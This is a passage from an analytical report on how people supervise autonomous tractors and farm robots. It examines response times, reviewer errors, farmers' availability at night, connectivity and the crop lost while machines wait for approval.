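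This does not remove the disagreement entirely. Both experiments counted correctly reported faults, and it is a little odd that Nunoo's volunteers got one fault in five wrong when a red indicator marked it. He also tested significance as if the 320 answers from 20 people were independent, which makes the result look firmer than it is. Settling the question would require testing the same people with both kinds of display.

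A stopped tractor that sends an alert is closer to Nunoo's arrangement than to Panfilov's. But neither experiment asked people to judge whether something in a picture was a hazard, as the supervisor of such a tractor must. Sensors can report an empty tank but can't tell a ditch from a shadow. Panfilov similarly recommends using indicators for machine faults and cameras for the surroundings, where they can help with obstacles, animals and people in the machine's path.

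Most volunteers preferred video on demand to a continuous picture (75% in Nunoo's experiment and 82% in Panfilov's). Panfilov's volunteers liked having video even though it made them less accurate, so a farmer's satisfaction with a camera feed is weak evidence that the feed improves decisions.

### Spoken alerts from several robots

A person who is busy with something else may find it easier to listen than to look. *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots* (Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) tested audio communication with 13 people from a university, who supervised five simulated robots travelling between crop rows while solving word-search puzzles. The robots failed 15 times in each session of about eight minutes. For each failure, the volunteer named the robot, learned what was wrong, and used one of three spoken commands to tell it to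 reverse and try again, to tell it to go around, or to say that a person would be sent.

Everyone completed four sessions, one each with coded sounds, short phrases such as "Error at red", full sentences, and no sound. In the silent session, they had to keep looking up from the puzzle to check the screen.

Participants liked the short phrases best. On a scale of one to seven, they rated the ease of diagnosing and fixing errors at 6.5 with phrases, 5.8 with sentences, 5.5 with coded sounds and 3.8 with silence. Full sentences took a few seconds longer than necessary, and participants who answered before a sentence ended had to repeat themselves because the system had not registered the command.

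The evidence that speech left people freer to do other work is much weaker. Participants found 1.73 words a minute with phrases and 1.44 in silence, but the differences among the four sessions could easily be due to chance. Kamboj and colleagues still list improved productivity among their contributions. Their data support only a preference for short phrases, since they report neither response times nor error rates for the robots' requests.

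The experiment draws attention to the length of the alert, a delay that designers control. Three unnecessary seconds of alert on each of 15 failures would take up 45 seconds of an eight-minute session, and the other stopped robots would have to wait during that time. The decisions in the experiment were easier than most on a farm. Each kind of failure had exactly one correct command, so people had to remember the command but not judge the scene.

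### Experience and the urge to step in

In the experiments described so far, a signal or display told people that a machine had a fault. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), supervisors had to judge this for themselves. Twenty-seven volunteers watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The robot was not a farm machine, but farm supervisors also have to decide when to help a machine. Each volunteer could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers made the robot fail at a known place and measured each person's timing relative to the moment it had been stuck there for ten seconds.

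The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot explored significantly more of the tunnel after help from an expert or an intermediate than it did alone, but not after help from a novice. In one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help, because it met no serious difficulty until late in the run and few people recognised the one mistake worth correcting.

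Confidence was a poor guide to performance. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered the confidence question. The main analysis treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, so the differences between the groups are less certain than the published probabilities imply.

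Expertise here means experience with robots, so the lesson for farms is less obvious than it looks. Somebody who has worked a field for 30 years can know its ditches well and still be a novice at predicting what the tractor will do next. Panfilov found that his five volunteers with farming experience did no better than the other 12. Five people are too few to settle whether farming experience helps someone supervise a machine from a screen, but so far there is no sign that it does.

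An approval gate removes the problem of timing, because the software determines when to ask. Most of Jiang and colleagues' volunteers, especially the novices, preferred a robot that asks for help. But the gate does not improve the quality of the answer, so if a new owner's judgement is no better than the machine's, waiting for it only adds delay.

### Why a farmer will usually take longer

Everyone in the Manitoba experiments was expecting an alert. They had agreed to take part, had just practised, and sat within reach of the button for sessions that lasted minutes. In Ezeagba's experiments, participants gave some of their attention to a web search, but they stayed in their seats.

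In the comparison of seven warnings that Mann and colleagues describe, even a small distraction, playing a game while watching the sprayer, slowed people's responses to every kind of warning. But having people do nothing but watch also has a drawback. Most of those who only watched in the experiment grew bored, and they yawned, blinked and shifted in their seats.

The measured times are therefore lower bounds for a farmer who is doing something else. The experiments provide useful evidence about two of the four parts of response time, understanding and deciding. They measure noticing under nearly ideal conditions and leave out delivery over a rural phone network. Suppose a farmer on a combine harvester takes four minutes to look at the phone and then 17 seconds to answer. A display that halved the 17 seconds would shorten the total response time by about 3%.

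The laboratory conditions match remote review more closely, since a remote reviewer also sits at a screen and expects requests. A reviewer at a desk with no other request open could plausibly answer within about 20 seconds, if the decision is as simple as those in the experiments. This estimate does not account for times when nobody is at the desk or near the phone.

### What a second reviewer adds

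A fast response has little value if it causes an accident. A person reviewing a stopped machine can wrongly approve it to continue when there is a real hazard, or wrongly refuse when there is none. Requiring reviewers to agree, as Deere did in 2022, reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong refusals. No error rates have been published for Deere's reviewers, so the figures below are assumptions chosen to illustrate this tradeoff.

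Suppose that each of two reviewers wrongly approves 5% of the real hazards that are visible in the picture, and that their mistakes are independent. Both then approve the same visible hazard in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. Suppose also that 1% of all hazards cannot be seen in the picture at all, such as a washed-out hole hidden behind the tall weed that stopped the tractor. Every reviewer will approve those. With *n* reviewers, the share of real hazards that they all approve is

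0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ

and this can never fall below 1%, however many people look.

Adding reviewers also increases the share of false stops that stay in place. If each reviewer independently and wrongly refuses to clear 5% of them, that share is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n reviewers, or 9.75% for two.

| Reviewers who must all agree | Real hazards approved, per 10,000 | False stops left halted |
|---|---|---|
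| 1 | 595 | 5% |
| 2 | 125 | 9.75% |
| 3 | 101 | 14.3% |

Adding a second reviewer prevents 470 wrong approvals in 10,000 hazards. Adding a third prevents only 24 more and leaves the tractor standing at almost one in seven false stops. At that point, a better camera position would help more than another reviewer. In a study by Mann and colleagues, people watched video from forward-facing cameras at various heights and angles and looked for frisbees lying on the soil. They rated the frisbees easiest to detect and interpret when the camera pointed 30 degrees below the horizontal. The study’s ratings measured difficulty, not how many frisbees people missed, but they suggest that a reviewer's error rate depends partly on how the camera is mounted.

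Assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently understates the risk, since some pictures are hard for every reviewer to judge. Suppose dust spoils one picture in ten, and each reviewer wrongly approves 32% of the hazards in dusty pictures and 2% of those in clear ones. Each reviewer's overall error rate is still 5%, but both now approve the same hazard in about 1.06% of cases, roughly four times the 0.25% expected if their mistakes were independent. Hazards that the picture does not show would raise this rate further. A company that measured its reviewers one at a time and multiplied their error rates would think its process much safer than it was.

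### False alarms and misplaced trust

Designers often accept false stops on purpose. Mann and colleagues describe an early system whose developers preferred false alarms to missed problems and proposed using people as "remote troubleshooters" to tell which alarms were real. They also describe a fleet of orchard tractors that worked on the same principle. When a tractor stopped for an obstacle, the supervisor checked the video and either sent a worker to clear the way or told the tractor to carry on. The supervisor was not expected to watch the video continuously.

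Both arrangements work only as long as the person keeps looking carefully, and a long run of false alarms gives people a reason to stop. The result, called alarm fatigue, is that people respond late, carelessly or not at all.

Even after review, the temptation to approve requests without looking can be strong. Suppose two independent reviewers, with the error rates assumed above, check 1,000 stops, 20 of them for real hazards. They clear most of the false stops, but about 96 go to the farmer, along with nearly all of the 20 hazards. The farmer receives about 115 requests instead of 1,000. Because five out of six are still for false stops, a farmer who approved every one without opening the picture would usually be right, but would send the tractor on towards every real hazard that the reviewers had caught.

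This is also why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Someone who approved all 1,000 of the original stops would score 98%, better than Nunoo's volunteers with video, but would wrongly approve the 20 that should have been refused to keep people safe.

Over-trust, or relying on a machine's judgement more than its record warrants, has a similar effect. There is little direct evidence from farm machines. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed in which novices ignored the confidence levels a robot reported. Ezeagba cites earlier research on warnings, according to which people may switch off an irritating alarm before they have dealt with the emergency. These findings make the danger credible for a farmer who receives many phone alerts, but they do not show how common it is.

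The Manitoba experiments were not designed to detect the effect of repeated false alarms, since their sessions were short and participants had no long history of such alarms to learn from. Panfilov did check for ordinary tiredness by comparing the first and second halves of his experiment. People did slightly better after the break, probably because they were still learning. This is reassuring for short laboratory sessions, but it is very weak evidence of how supervisors would perform in the third week of autumn tillage.

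Watching reviewers' normal work would not reveal the problem quickly either. If 1,000 stops include 20 real hazards, a reviewer who wrongly approves 5% of the hazards makes one mistake, and a reviewer who wrongly approves 10% makes two. A company could learn much more by occasionally adding pictures of known hazards to the queue and counting how many its reviewers approve.

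## When are farmers and remote operators available to answer?

Availability, the chance that a request can reach somebody able to decide, is separate from response speed. The volunteers in the laboratory experiments were awake, seated and expecting a warning. A farmer who could otherwise answer in 20 seconds may be asleep, at another job or out of signal when a tractor sends a request.

The typical response time can be short even when availability is poor. Suppose a farmer answers nine requests out of ten in two minutes and sleeps through the tenth, which waits six hours. The median wait is two minutes, but the average is almost 38. Answering the nine requests twice as fast would reduce the average by less than a minute, while having somebody else answer the tenth in ten minutes would reduce it to under three minutes.

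### Nights, harvests and short dry spells

John Deere advertises its tillage system as a way to "beat the weather" and use good soil conditions while they last, but farmers have little attention to spare at such times. In The Verge's *John Deere's self-driving tractor lets farmers leave the cab — and the field*, Deere vice president Deanna Kovar calls tillage a "competing priority" job, which farmers usually do around harvest and may put off for more pressing work. The supervisor of a driverless tillage tractor on a dry October day is therefore quite likely to be driving a combine. That farmer may be slow to answer but is awake and probably has a phone within reach.

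At night the farmer may not answer at all. The 2022 tractor could run 24 hours a day and needed to stop for fuel only every eight to ten hours, according to Tech Brew's *John Deere thinks its self-driving tractor can help feed the world* (2022). A farmer who fills the tank at ten in the evening can sleep until six without the tractor running out of fuel, but a pipe or a washed-out ditch can stop it at any time during the night.

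When Deere announced the tractor in January 2022, Kovar told The Verge that the company did not want to alert the farmer every time the tractor stopped, because "this could be two in the morning". Deere's contractors screened the stops first, which spared the farmer some needless waking, but stops that needed the farmer's decision could still come at that hour.

Farmers still seem to sleep at night during the busiest weeks of the year, though less than usual. Green (2022), in *Study eyes reducing sleep deprivation dangers in ag work*, describes a project in which 40 agricultural workers from Nebraska and four other Midwestern states wore a motion sensor on the wrist for one busy week and one ordinary week. They slept 28 minutes less a night in the busy week. One farmer interviewed for *Mental Health Stressors and Barriers to Support Among Rural Farmers* described a greater loss, saying that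 harvest meant long hours, poor meals and no sleep.

*The Association of Sleep Loss and Balance Stability in Farmers* (Siu, Huang and colleagues, 2015) used a similar device before, during and after planting and harvest. All five men who completed the study slept at least five hours every night, although the researchers had expected to find farmers working for days on very little sleep. Three others dropped out, for reasons that included being too busy, so the study may have missed the farmers who slept least.

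*Lifestyle parameters of Japanese agricultural and non-agricultural workers* reports that farm workers under 60 went to bed at 22:28 and woke at 5:21 on average, while those aged 60 or over went to bed at 21:45 and woke at 5:01. Bedtimes in Nebraska during harvest may well be later, but about seven hours of sleep is a reasonable working estimate. If a tractor ran around the clock and sent approval requests at an even rate, 29% of them would arrive while the farmer was asleep.

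Farmers also work for much of their waking hours. Siu and colleagues cite a survey of farm owner-operators in Saskatchewan, Canada, who worked an average of 70 hours a week in spring and autumn, 60 in summer and 28 in winter. Seventy hours of work and 49 of sleep leave 49 of the week's 168 hours for everything else. These are seasonal averages, and a dry week at harvest would presumably leave fewer free hours.

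Waking the farmer can also create a safety risk. The five men in the balance study stood less steadily after nights that were shorter than their own average. The sample is tiny, and the researchers did not measure accidents, but a farmer who gets up at 2 a.m. to look at a picture may be driving a combine at 8 a.m. Siu and colleagues know of no rules or guidance limiting the hours of self-employed farmers, although transport workers have such rules.

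### Is there anyone else on the farm?

If the farm has a second person, they could take the alert while the farmer sleeps. The US Department of Agriculture's statistics service counted 3.4 million producers (people who make decisions for a farm) on 1.9 million farms in 2022, or fewer than two per farm (USDA NASS, 2024). Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) counted 299,725 workers on 127,976 farms in 2023, or 2.3 per farm, and 86.8% of the workers were the farm holder or a relative. The person most likely to cover for the farmer is therefore a family member, who may well be asleep in the same house.

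Most commercial farms in England are probably too small for a rota. *Agricultural workforce in England at 1 June 2025* (2025), a government survey, sorts 101,890 commercial holdings by the number of full-time workers their crops and animals would typically require, and about 80% require fewer than two. Some of these farms have more people than that, because many of them work part time, but few could keep somebody awake every night through a long season.

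Many farmers also have another job. USDA Economic Research Service's *2022 Census of Agriculture* reports that about 40% of American farmers worked at least 200 days off the farm in 2022. The share was 35% on farms with only one producer, where no second producer could take over during the working day. Siu and colleagues note that part-time farmers may do their fieldwork in the evenings and on weekends.

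A farmer with an office job in town can often look at a picture and approve a detour during the workday, perhaps faster than someone driving a combine. But if a pipe needs moving, the same farmer may not be able to get there until evening. Availability therefore depends on whether the request can be handled by phone or requires a visit.

These counts overstate the problem for the farms most likely to own a large autonomous tractor, because they count a smallholding the same as a farm of several thousand acres. *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lacy, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) reports that small family farms whose main operator has another principal occupation make up 39% of American farms but have only 12.9% of the farmland. Large-scale family farms are fewer than 5% of farms and have about a third of the farmland.

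Few operators of those bigger farms have a second job. In 2018, 11% did on large farms and 3% on very large ones, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Nearly half of all principal operators of family farms and their spouses*. Their competing work is on the farm itself. Cheaper retrofit kits could bring these machines to part-time farmers, who have a good deal to gain from a tractor that works alone during office hours but would be the least able to visit it.

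### On call for a milking robot

Dairy farmers who use milking robots can already be called at any hour, because the robots clean cows' teats, attach the cups and milk day and night without anyone present. *Automatic Milking Systems*, a guide from the New South Wales agriculture department in Australia (NSW DPI), defines a "stop alarm" as a complete halt that calls the operator to the dairy for a physical task or an inspection. The guide gives a common target of fewer than two stop alarms a week.

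The same guide says a robot should be busy with milking or cleaning for more than 85% of the day, or about 143 hours a week. On a farm with one robot, two stop alarms a week would mean one call for every 71 hours of work. A driverless tractor with the same call rate could work seven ten-hour nights for each call. But the guide gives a target rather than a measurement, and it does not separate daytime calls from night calls.

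*Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems* (2016) has figures for the night. The researchers sent a survey to every Finnish farm with milking robots in 2014. About a quarter of the farms replied, and the researchers analysed answers from 228 farmers, one per farm.

| Finnish farmers with milking robots | Share |
|---|---|
| None or few night alarms a month | 87.3% |
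| Night alarms at least weekly | 11.8% |
| Night alarms almost every day | 0.9% |
| Stress from night alarms | 71.5% |
| Stress from trusting relief or hired workers with the robot | 67.6% |
| Stress from being on standby around the clock | 51.7% |

About seven in ten farmers reported at least some stress from the alarms, though only 12.7% had an alarm every week or more. Even if every farmer in that 12.7% reported stress, at least 59% of all respondents had alarms less than weekly, if at all, and still found them stressful. Knowing that the phone may ring seems to be stressful in itself.

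Farmers evidently tolerate being on call when the robot saves them enough work and rarely wakes them. In the same survey, 47.8% said their mental stress had fallen overall since they gave up conventional milking, while 31.6% said it had risen. Canadian robot owners rated the improvement in their quality of life at 4.5 out of 5, according to Dairy Herd Management's *Why Dairy Producers Say Robotic Milking is the Key*.

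Most of the Finnish farms had people who could, in principle, share the duty of answering alarms. Two to four people looked after the animals on 89.9% of them, 46.1% had hired dairy workers, and 95.2% used a relief worker during the farmer's annual holiday, a service that Finland provides by law. The survey did not establish who took the alarms on an ordinary night. Two-thirds of farmers felt some stress about leaving the robot to relief or hired workers, and 18.9% had few or no written instructions for them. A neighbour who agrees to answer a tractor's requests would need to know at least where the ditches are, when to refuse a detour and whom to wake.

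The survey also gives no count of unanswered alarms. In Ag Proud's *Reflections from a retired milking robot technician*, the writer recalls reaching farms at one or two in the morning and finding no sign of anyone. More than once, a customer did not answer the phone on a cold night, and thawing the frozen milk lines took most of a day. One technician's memories cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that some farmers miss night calls even when their animals and equipment depend on an answer.

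The strain of being on standby probably applies to tractors too, as does the need for a deputy whom the farmer trusts. The alarm rates for milking robots do not apply, because a milking robot stays in one place, while a tractor encounters dust, wildlife and ground that has changed since its last pass.

Farmers also have less reason to get up for a halted tractor than for cows, which cannot go unmilked for long. The halt may lose only the rest of the night's work, so a tired farmer could sensibly leave the tractor until morning. USDA NASS found that 70% of American producers live on their farm, but a field may be miles from the house, while a milking barn seldom is.

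Being on call for an autonomous tractor is easier than being on call for a dairy in two ways. Field seasons last weeks, so nobody has to be on call all year. And a stop alarm in a dairy means someone has to go to the barn, while a person can resolve some field stops by looking at a picture and tapping a phone. Someone in another state can do that, provided the request reaches them.

### A signal at both ends

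An approval request has to leave the tractor over one connection and reach the farmer's phone over another. In February and March 2026, the National Farmers' Union (NFU), which represents farmers in England and Wales, surveyed 642 members about their connections. Only 17% had a reliable mobile signal in all outdoor locations on the farm, and 5% had no access to 4G or 5G, according to the NFU's *Connectivity issues are holding rural businesses back as farmers call for action* (2026).

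The NFU's previous survey, of 661 members, put the share with reliable outdoor signal at 22%. The fall to 17% is somewhat more than chance would usually produce between random samples of this size, but members chose whether to reply, so the drop may reflect who answered. TechRadar's *Farmers say poor rural connectivity is leaving them behind* reports that the figure was also 17% in an NFU survey from Michael Gove's time as Environment Secretary, which ended in 2019. Newer networks have reached many farms since then, and 38% of members now have access to 5G, but farmers are no more likely to say that they have a signal everywhere they work.

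One hollow without signal is enough to put a farm among the 83%, so the figure is not the share of requests that would fail. A moving tractor might cross a dead spot in a minute, but one that halts there cannot send its pictures until the signal returns or somebody comes. The NFU's vice-president, Robyn Munt, sees a "clear gap" between official coverage data and what farmers experience, so it is worth testing a field with a phone before relying on a coverage map.

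A satellite link can send an approval request from a field with no mobile signal, but the farmer's phone still needs a mobile signal or home Wi-Fi to receive it. A farmer in bed is often better connected than one on a combine, but has to wake up to answer. The satellite link helps most when the person answering is in an office with a fixed line.

### Paying somebody to stay awake

A company can employ people to answer at night, as Deere did with its contractors in 2022 and Carbon Robotics does in its control room. The Verge does not report how many contractors Deere used or what hours they worked.

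Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, sickness and training take up a sixth of their time, it takes about five people. Covering only the ten hours of each night takes about two. A farm that needs fewer than two full-time workers in total cannot provide either kind of cover, but a company can use one desk to serve many farms.

Sharing a desk of remote operators works less well when every customer needs it in the same weeks. Autumn tillage follows harvest, so farms in one region will tend to run their tractors on the same dry nights. A team sized for an average night would fall behind in October, but hiring enough operators for the busiest nights would leave them with little to do in January. A company with customers in both hemispheres, or with several kinds of field job, could even out the demand.

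Remote operators' availability also depends on their time zone. Two in the morning in Iowa is midnight in Richland, Washington, where Carbon Robotics has its operators, so they would have to work a night shift to cover that hour. In England it is eight in the morning for most of the autumn, so a reviewer there could answer Iowa's night requests during an ordinary working day.

The table below compares these kinds of cover for a request sent at 2 a.m. Every input is an assumption. The tractor's mobile link works 95% of the time, or 99% if it uses a satellite link instead. The farmhouse has a signal 95% of the time, and each person there wakes to 60% of the alerts that arrive. Someone is free at the company's desk 98% of the time.

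| Who covers the night | Tractor's link | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| One farmer | Mobile | 54% |
| One farmer | Satellite | 56% |
| Two people in the same house | Mobile | 76% |
| Staffed desk | Mobile | 93% |
| Staffed desk | Satellite | 97% |

The first figure is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60. With two people in the house, the chance that at least one wakes is 1 − 0.40², or 84%, if they wake independently. That assumption is optimistic for a couple who share a bedroom and one phone. When the farmer is asleep, a second person adds 22 percentage points to availability, while a better link adds only two. By day, if the farmer answered 95% of the alerts that arrived, availability would be 86% with the mobile link and 89% with the satellite link.

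A staffed desk has this advantage only for decisions that its staff are authorised to make and can make from a picture. If a person has appeared near the tractor, or a shear bolt has broken, somebody has to drive to the field. The desk must then wake the farmer, and the chance of success falls back towards the figure in the first row of the table. Ringing the house repeatedly and then trying a second number would probably work better than a single phone alert, although no field trial has measured the gain.

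Records from working machines could replace these assumptions. Deere, Carbon Robotics and PTx describe their systems on product pages and in interviews, but don't provide logs there of how long field requests waited for an answer by day or night. To measure availability, a log would have to include unanswered requests, because an average over answered requests alone would miss cases such as a farmer sleeping through an alert and restarting the tractor by hand in the morning.

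## How much work is lost while machines wait for an answer?

A halted tractor loses ten minutes of work whether the farmer spent those minutes asleep, on a combine or out of signal. The effect on a day's work depends on how often the tractor stops as well as on how long each answer takes. Suppose it stops *s* times per hour of work and waits *W* hours each time. Each hour of work then takes 1 + *sW* hours to complete, so the share of its time that the tractor spends working is

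1 / (1 + *sW*)

For example, if a tractor stops twice per hour of work and waits ten minutes each time, the hour's work takes an hour and twenty minutes, and the tractor is working 75% of the time. The 23-second wait in the table is Deere's 2022 figure for clearing a false alarm. The stop rates and the other waits are illustrative.

| Stops per working hour | 23-second wait | Ten-minute wait | One-hour wait | Hours worked in a six-hour night if nobody answers |
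|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 92% | 67% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 98% | 91% | 4.5 |

The working share depends only on the product of *s* and *W*, so fewer false stops and faster answers can substitute for each other. With two ten-minute stops an hour, halving either the stops or the waits would raise the share to 86%. Fewer stops also mean fewer interruptions for the farmer. Once answers take 23 seconds, making them instant would add only 1.3 percentage points to the working share.

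This substitution fails at night if nobody will answer before morning, because the first stop ends the work. If stops occur at random at a steady rate, the chance that the tractor is still working after *t* hours is e^(−*st*). Adding up these chances over a night of *T* hours gives the expected working time:

(1 − e^(−*sT*)) / *s*

This formula produces the last column of the table. It does not contain *W*, so the result is the same even if a farmer can answer in 20 seconds when awake.

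On many nights the farmer will wake to some alerts and miss others. The assumed availability for a 2 a.m. request is 54% for one farmer with a mobile link and 97% for a staffed desk with a satellite link. Only a missed request ends the night's work, so *s* in the formula becomes *s* × (1 − availability), ignoring the short waits for answered requests. At two stops an hour, the tractor works an average of 1.1 of the six hours with the farmer on call and 5.0 with the desk. If better obstacle detection cut the stops to one every five hours, the tractor would work an average of 4.6 hours with the farmer alone, almost as long as with the desk at two stops an hour.

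### From lost hours to lost crop

Lost hours reduce yield only if the job has a best date. *Agricultural Machinery Management Data* (2006), a standard from the American Society of Agricultural and Biological Engineers (ASABE), treats the cost of delay as essentially zero for tillage and other work with little urgency. An autonomous tillage tractor could therefore wait for hours without reducing yield, unless the delay holds up sowing.

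Planting, spraying and harvesting are less forgiving. Their timeliness cost is the yield or quality lost because the work comes later than the best date. Agricultural engineers have a standard formula for it, which de Toro (2004), in *Assessment of Field Machinery Performance in Variable Weather Conditions*, gives in this form, with some letters changed here:

timeliness cost = *K* × *A*² × *Y* × *V* / (*Z* × *G* × *C* × *p*)

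*K* is the share of the crop's value lost per day of delay, *A* the area, *Y* the yield and *V* the price. *G* is the number of working hours in a day, *C* the area covered per hour, and *p* the chance that a day is fit for the work. *Z* is 2 if the job starts on the best date and runs late, or 4 if the farmer can spread it evenly around that date.

The job takes *A* / (*G* × *C* × *p*) calendar days. If it starts on the best date, the average acre is done half that many days late, which is why *Z* is 2 in the formula. The cost is this average delay multiplied by *K* and by the value of the whole crop.

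Waiting reduces the area covered per hour from *C* to *C* / (1 + *sW*), so it multiplies the timeliness cost by 1 + *sW*. Two ten-minute waits per hour of work raise the cost by a third.

Suppose a driverless planter starts on 800 acres of Illinois corn on 1 May. It plants eight acres an hour while moving and can work 12 hours a day. Three days in five are fit for planting, or about 4.2 a week. *Update on corn planting progress and prospects* (Fontes, 2026) reports a similar 3.5 to 4.8 suitable days a week in Illinois over four weeks of that spring. In trials at several Illinois sites since 2007, corn yielded most when planted by the end of April and about 7% less when planted on 15 May, a loss of about 0.47% a day from an average maximum of 220 bushels an acre.

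If the planter never waited, it would finish in 14 calendar days, and late planting would still reduce the harvest by about 5,700 bushels. Two 23-second waits an hour would add about 70 bushels to that loss. Two ten-minute waits an hour would stretch planting to 18.5 days and add 1,900 bushels to the loss, or 2.4 bushels an acre. At an assumed price of $4.50 a bushel, the ten-minute waits would cost about $8,600.

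The result depends heavily on *K*. Purdue Extension's *From South to North* puts the decline at about 0.3% a day after 1 May, rising to about 1% a day by the end of the month. At 0.3%, the ten-minute waits would reduce the harvest by about 1,200 bushels. The assumption of a constant daily loss also fails for long delays. In Fontes's data, the loss is 12% on 31 May and 21% eight days later. Hour-long waits would extend planting into the second week of June, when the formula understates the loss, though a farmer would surely have taken over the driving long before then.

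The 1,900 bushels are a loss relative to what the same farm would have harvested in the same season without the waits. The formula does not predict the harvest itself, because planting date accounts for only 13% of the year-to-year variation in statewide yields, according to Purdue Extension's *The Planting Date Conundrum for Corn*.

A farmer choosing between this planter and a tractor with a driver needs to compare acres planted per day. A driver who works 12 hours at eight acres an hour plants 96 acres. With ten-minute waits, the driverless planter averages only six acres an hour but plants 108 acres in an 18-hour day. The extra six hours help only if somebody answers the planter's requests during them. If nobody does, at two stops an hour the planter would work for half an hour, plant four acres, and sit idle for the rest of that time.

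### Why one lost day can become several

The chance *p* is an average, but wet and dry days tend to come in runs. USDA NASS's *Crop Progress & Condition* (2025) reported 2.3 days suitable for fieldwork in Iowa in the week ending 27 April 2025. Three weeks later, USDA NASS reported 6.6. Practical Farmers of Iowa's *Do Cover Crops Increase the Number of Days Suitable for Field Work?* (2026) gives official estimates that Iowa and neighbouring states averaged about 50 suitable days in the 11 weeks from April to mid-June 2025. It also cites a finding that Iowa has lost one suitable spring day every six years since 1964.

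In the American Midwest, a day suitable for fieldwork has about an 80% chance of being followed by another, according to ASABE. If waiting for an answer leaves a field unfinished, the planter can therefore usually finish it the next day. When the next day is unsuitable, the field waits more than four days on average, assuming 60% of all days are suitable.

De Toro simulated 15 or 20 years of daily weather on Swedish cereal farms to capture this kind of variation. In a case study of farms that pooled their machinery, the annual timeliness cost ranged from €10 to €120 a hectare, even when the machinery had enough capacity. Costs varied less from year to year when the machinery could cover more ground in a day. Waiting reduces the ground covered in a day, so it probably does most of its harm in bad years, and a trial in a dry season would understate that harm.

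For spraying, the loss can appear suddenly once waits pass a certain length. Suppose the forecast is for three calm hours, and the job needs two hours of work. The machine stops twice per hour of work. Ten-minute waits stretch the job to two hours and 40 minutes, which still fits. Twenty-minute waits stretch it to three hours and 20 minutes, so a tenth of the field is still unsprayed when the wind rises.

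### One person and several machines

One person can supervise several machines if each needs attention only now and then. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once, and estimate it as

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person takes to get it working again. A tractor that stops twice per working hour has a neglect time of 30 minutes. If each answer takes two minutes, fan-out is (30 + 2) / 2, or 16 tractors.

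A high fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

The figure of 16 also assumes that the person notices every stop at once and that no two tractors need help together. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine waits before the person turns to it, *WT*:

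fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each tractor waits four minutes before the farmer looks at the phone, fan-out falls from 16 to 6.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. The average delay was 81.5 seconds while the person worked on a drone's problem, 35.0 seconds while a drone queued behind another, and 263.7 seconds when the person had not realised that a drone needed help. Including these waits reduced the estimated number of drones one person could control (the fan-out) by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

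The 36% reduction came from a version where the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. This saved the operators some work, but they still overlooked other problems. Operators whose software recommended schedule changes struggled most in the busy sessions, because they concentrated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. A tractor that sends an alert when it stops should also be easier to notice than a drone circling over the wrong place. Even so, the experiment suggests that designers of farm systems should help operators notice when a machine needs them before trying to reduce the time operators take to answer.

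Fan-out gives an upper limit, but it does not show how much work is lost below that limit. The machine-repair queue, a standard model in operations research, does. In its simplest form, one person looks after *N* machines that stop at random, and deals with them one at a time. Let *r* be the stop rate multiplied by the average answer time. With two stops per working hour and two-minute answers, both assumed, *r* is 2 × 1/30, or 1/15. The chance that no machine needs help is

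*P*₀ = 1 / [1 + *Nr* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*² + … + *N*!*r*ᴺ]

and the average number of machines working is (1 − *P*₀) / *r*. The model also assumes that answer times vary randomly around their average and that the person is always available.

| Machines per person | Share of time working | Average wait per stop | Share of time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 2.0 minutes | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 2.6 minutes | 31% |
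| 10 | 88% | 3.9 minutes | 59% |
| 12 | 86% | 4.8 minutes | 69% |
| 16 | 80% | 7.4 minutes | 86% |
| 30 | 50% | 30 minutes | Almost 100% |

With ten machines, the person is busy for about 35 minutes of each hour. This is less than the 40 minutes that 20 two-minute stops would take, because a tractor that is already waiting cannot stop again.

Going from 10 machines to 16 adds four working machines on average, but going from 16 to 30 adds only about two, because one person giving two-minute answers can keep no more than 15 machines working. Olsen and Goodrich call this a performance plateau. The practical limit probably comes before the plateau. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. This supervisor reaches that level at about 12 machines.

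Two people who jointly look after 20 machines keep 91% of them working, compared with 88% if each looks after a separate ten, because one can answer while the other is busy. A company's control room therefore has a small advantage over two farmers working separately, provided its operators can solve the problem from a screen.

### When the person has to walk to the robot

In their simulation, Kamboj and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that a third of the robots' failures required somebody to go to the field. That share still illustrates how visits dominate the average wait. If a visit takes 20 minutes and a remote answer takes two, the average wait is eight minutes, and visits account for five-sixths of it. Halving the remote answer time would shorten the average by only 40 seconds.

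Walking to the robot can take up much of a visit. *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management* (Udekwe, Seyyedhasani and Qadri) assumes a sustained walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, so reaching a robot 500 metres away takes six minutes. If a robot needed two such visits for every hour it worked, the walk alone would keep it idle for a sixth of the time.

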